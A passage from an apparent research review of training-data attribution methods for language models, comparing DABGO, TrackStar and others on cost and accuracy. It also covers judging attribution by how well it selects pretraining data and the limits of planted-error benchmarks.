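DABGO avoids computing a gradient for each training text, but it requires two passes through the whole corpus for every output it traces. Tracing the 5,415 facts in the TrackStar study would take 10,830 passes. Its published tests use GPT-2-style models and at most 230 million tokens of training text.

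In the test on Wikipedia text, one training step on DABGO's top ten examples changed the probability of the output by 78% on average. The change was 57% for BM25 and 9% for both TrackStar and random examples. TrackStar's poor result conflicts with its success on the 8B model. The researchers left out the part of R that depends on the queries, but omitting it had little effect on influence in the original Wikipedia test (0.87% without it and 0.90% with it). The small model or a difference in implementation may be responsible. The score also counts increases and decreases in probability equally, so it differs from the test TrackStar did well on.

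### Judging attribution by better training data

Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution should be judged by whether it improves decisions about pretraining data. A ranking of documents applies only to the model that produced it, but if researchers can work out what the influential documents have in common, they can use that property to select new data. They would then compare this method with simpler ways of selecting data, allowing each the same total computation, including any used for attribution. Matlin and colleagues say their position fails if attribution doesn't do better in this comparison, which they haven't run.

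In an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic language, deleting the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Penalizing about 2% of the tokens during pretraining reduced it by a factor of 4 to 10. CATT's results also showed that a score for a whole document can hide the few tokens that matter.

A developer choosing data can reasonably judge a method by whether it improves pretraining, but fact tracing needs its own test. A method could identify useful kinds of text and still fail to find the source of one false answer. Matlin and colleagues also explicitly exclude searching for documents that support a claim.

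### Planted errors remain a small-scale test

None of these pretraining studies tests whether a method can separate false statements from similar true ones, which is what DATE-LM's corrupted facts were designed to measure. TrackStar's tests mostly trace correct answers, and Sindlinger and colleagues remove true statements. Li and colleagues come closer to pretraining conditions by continuing to pretrain models on FakeWiki's invented articles, but those articles don't contradict anything the models already know. Grad-Sim's success at finding corrupted examples on DATE-LM may therefore not extend to a false claim in a web corpus, where the true version may appear thousands of times.
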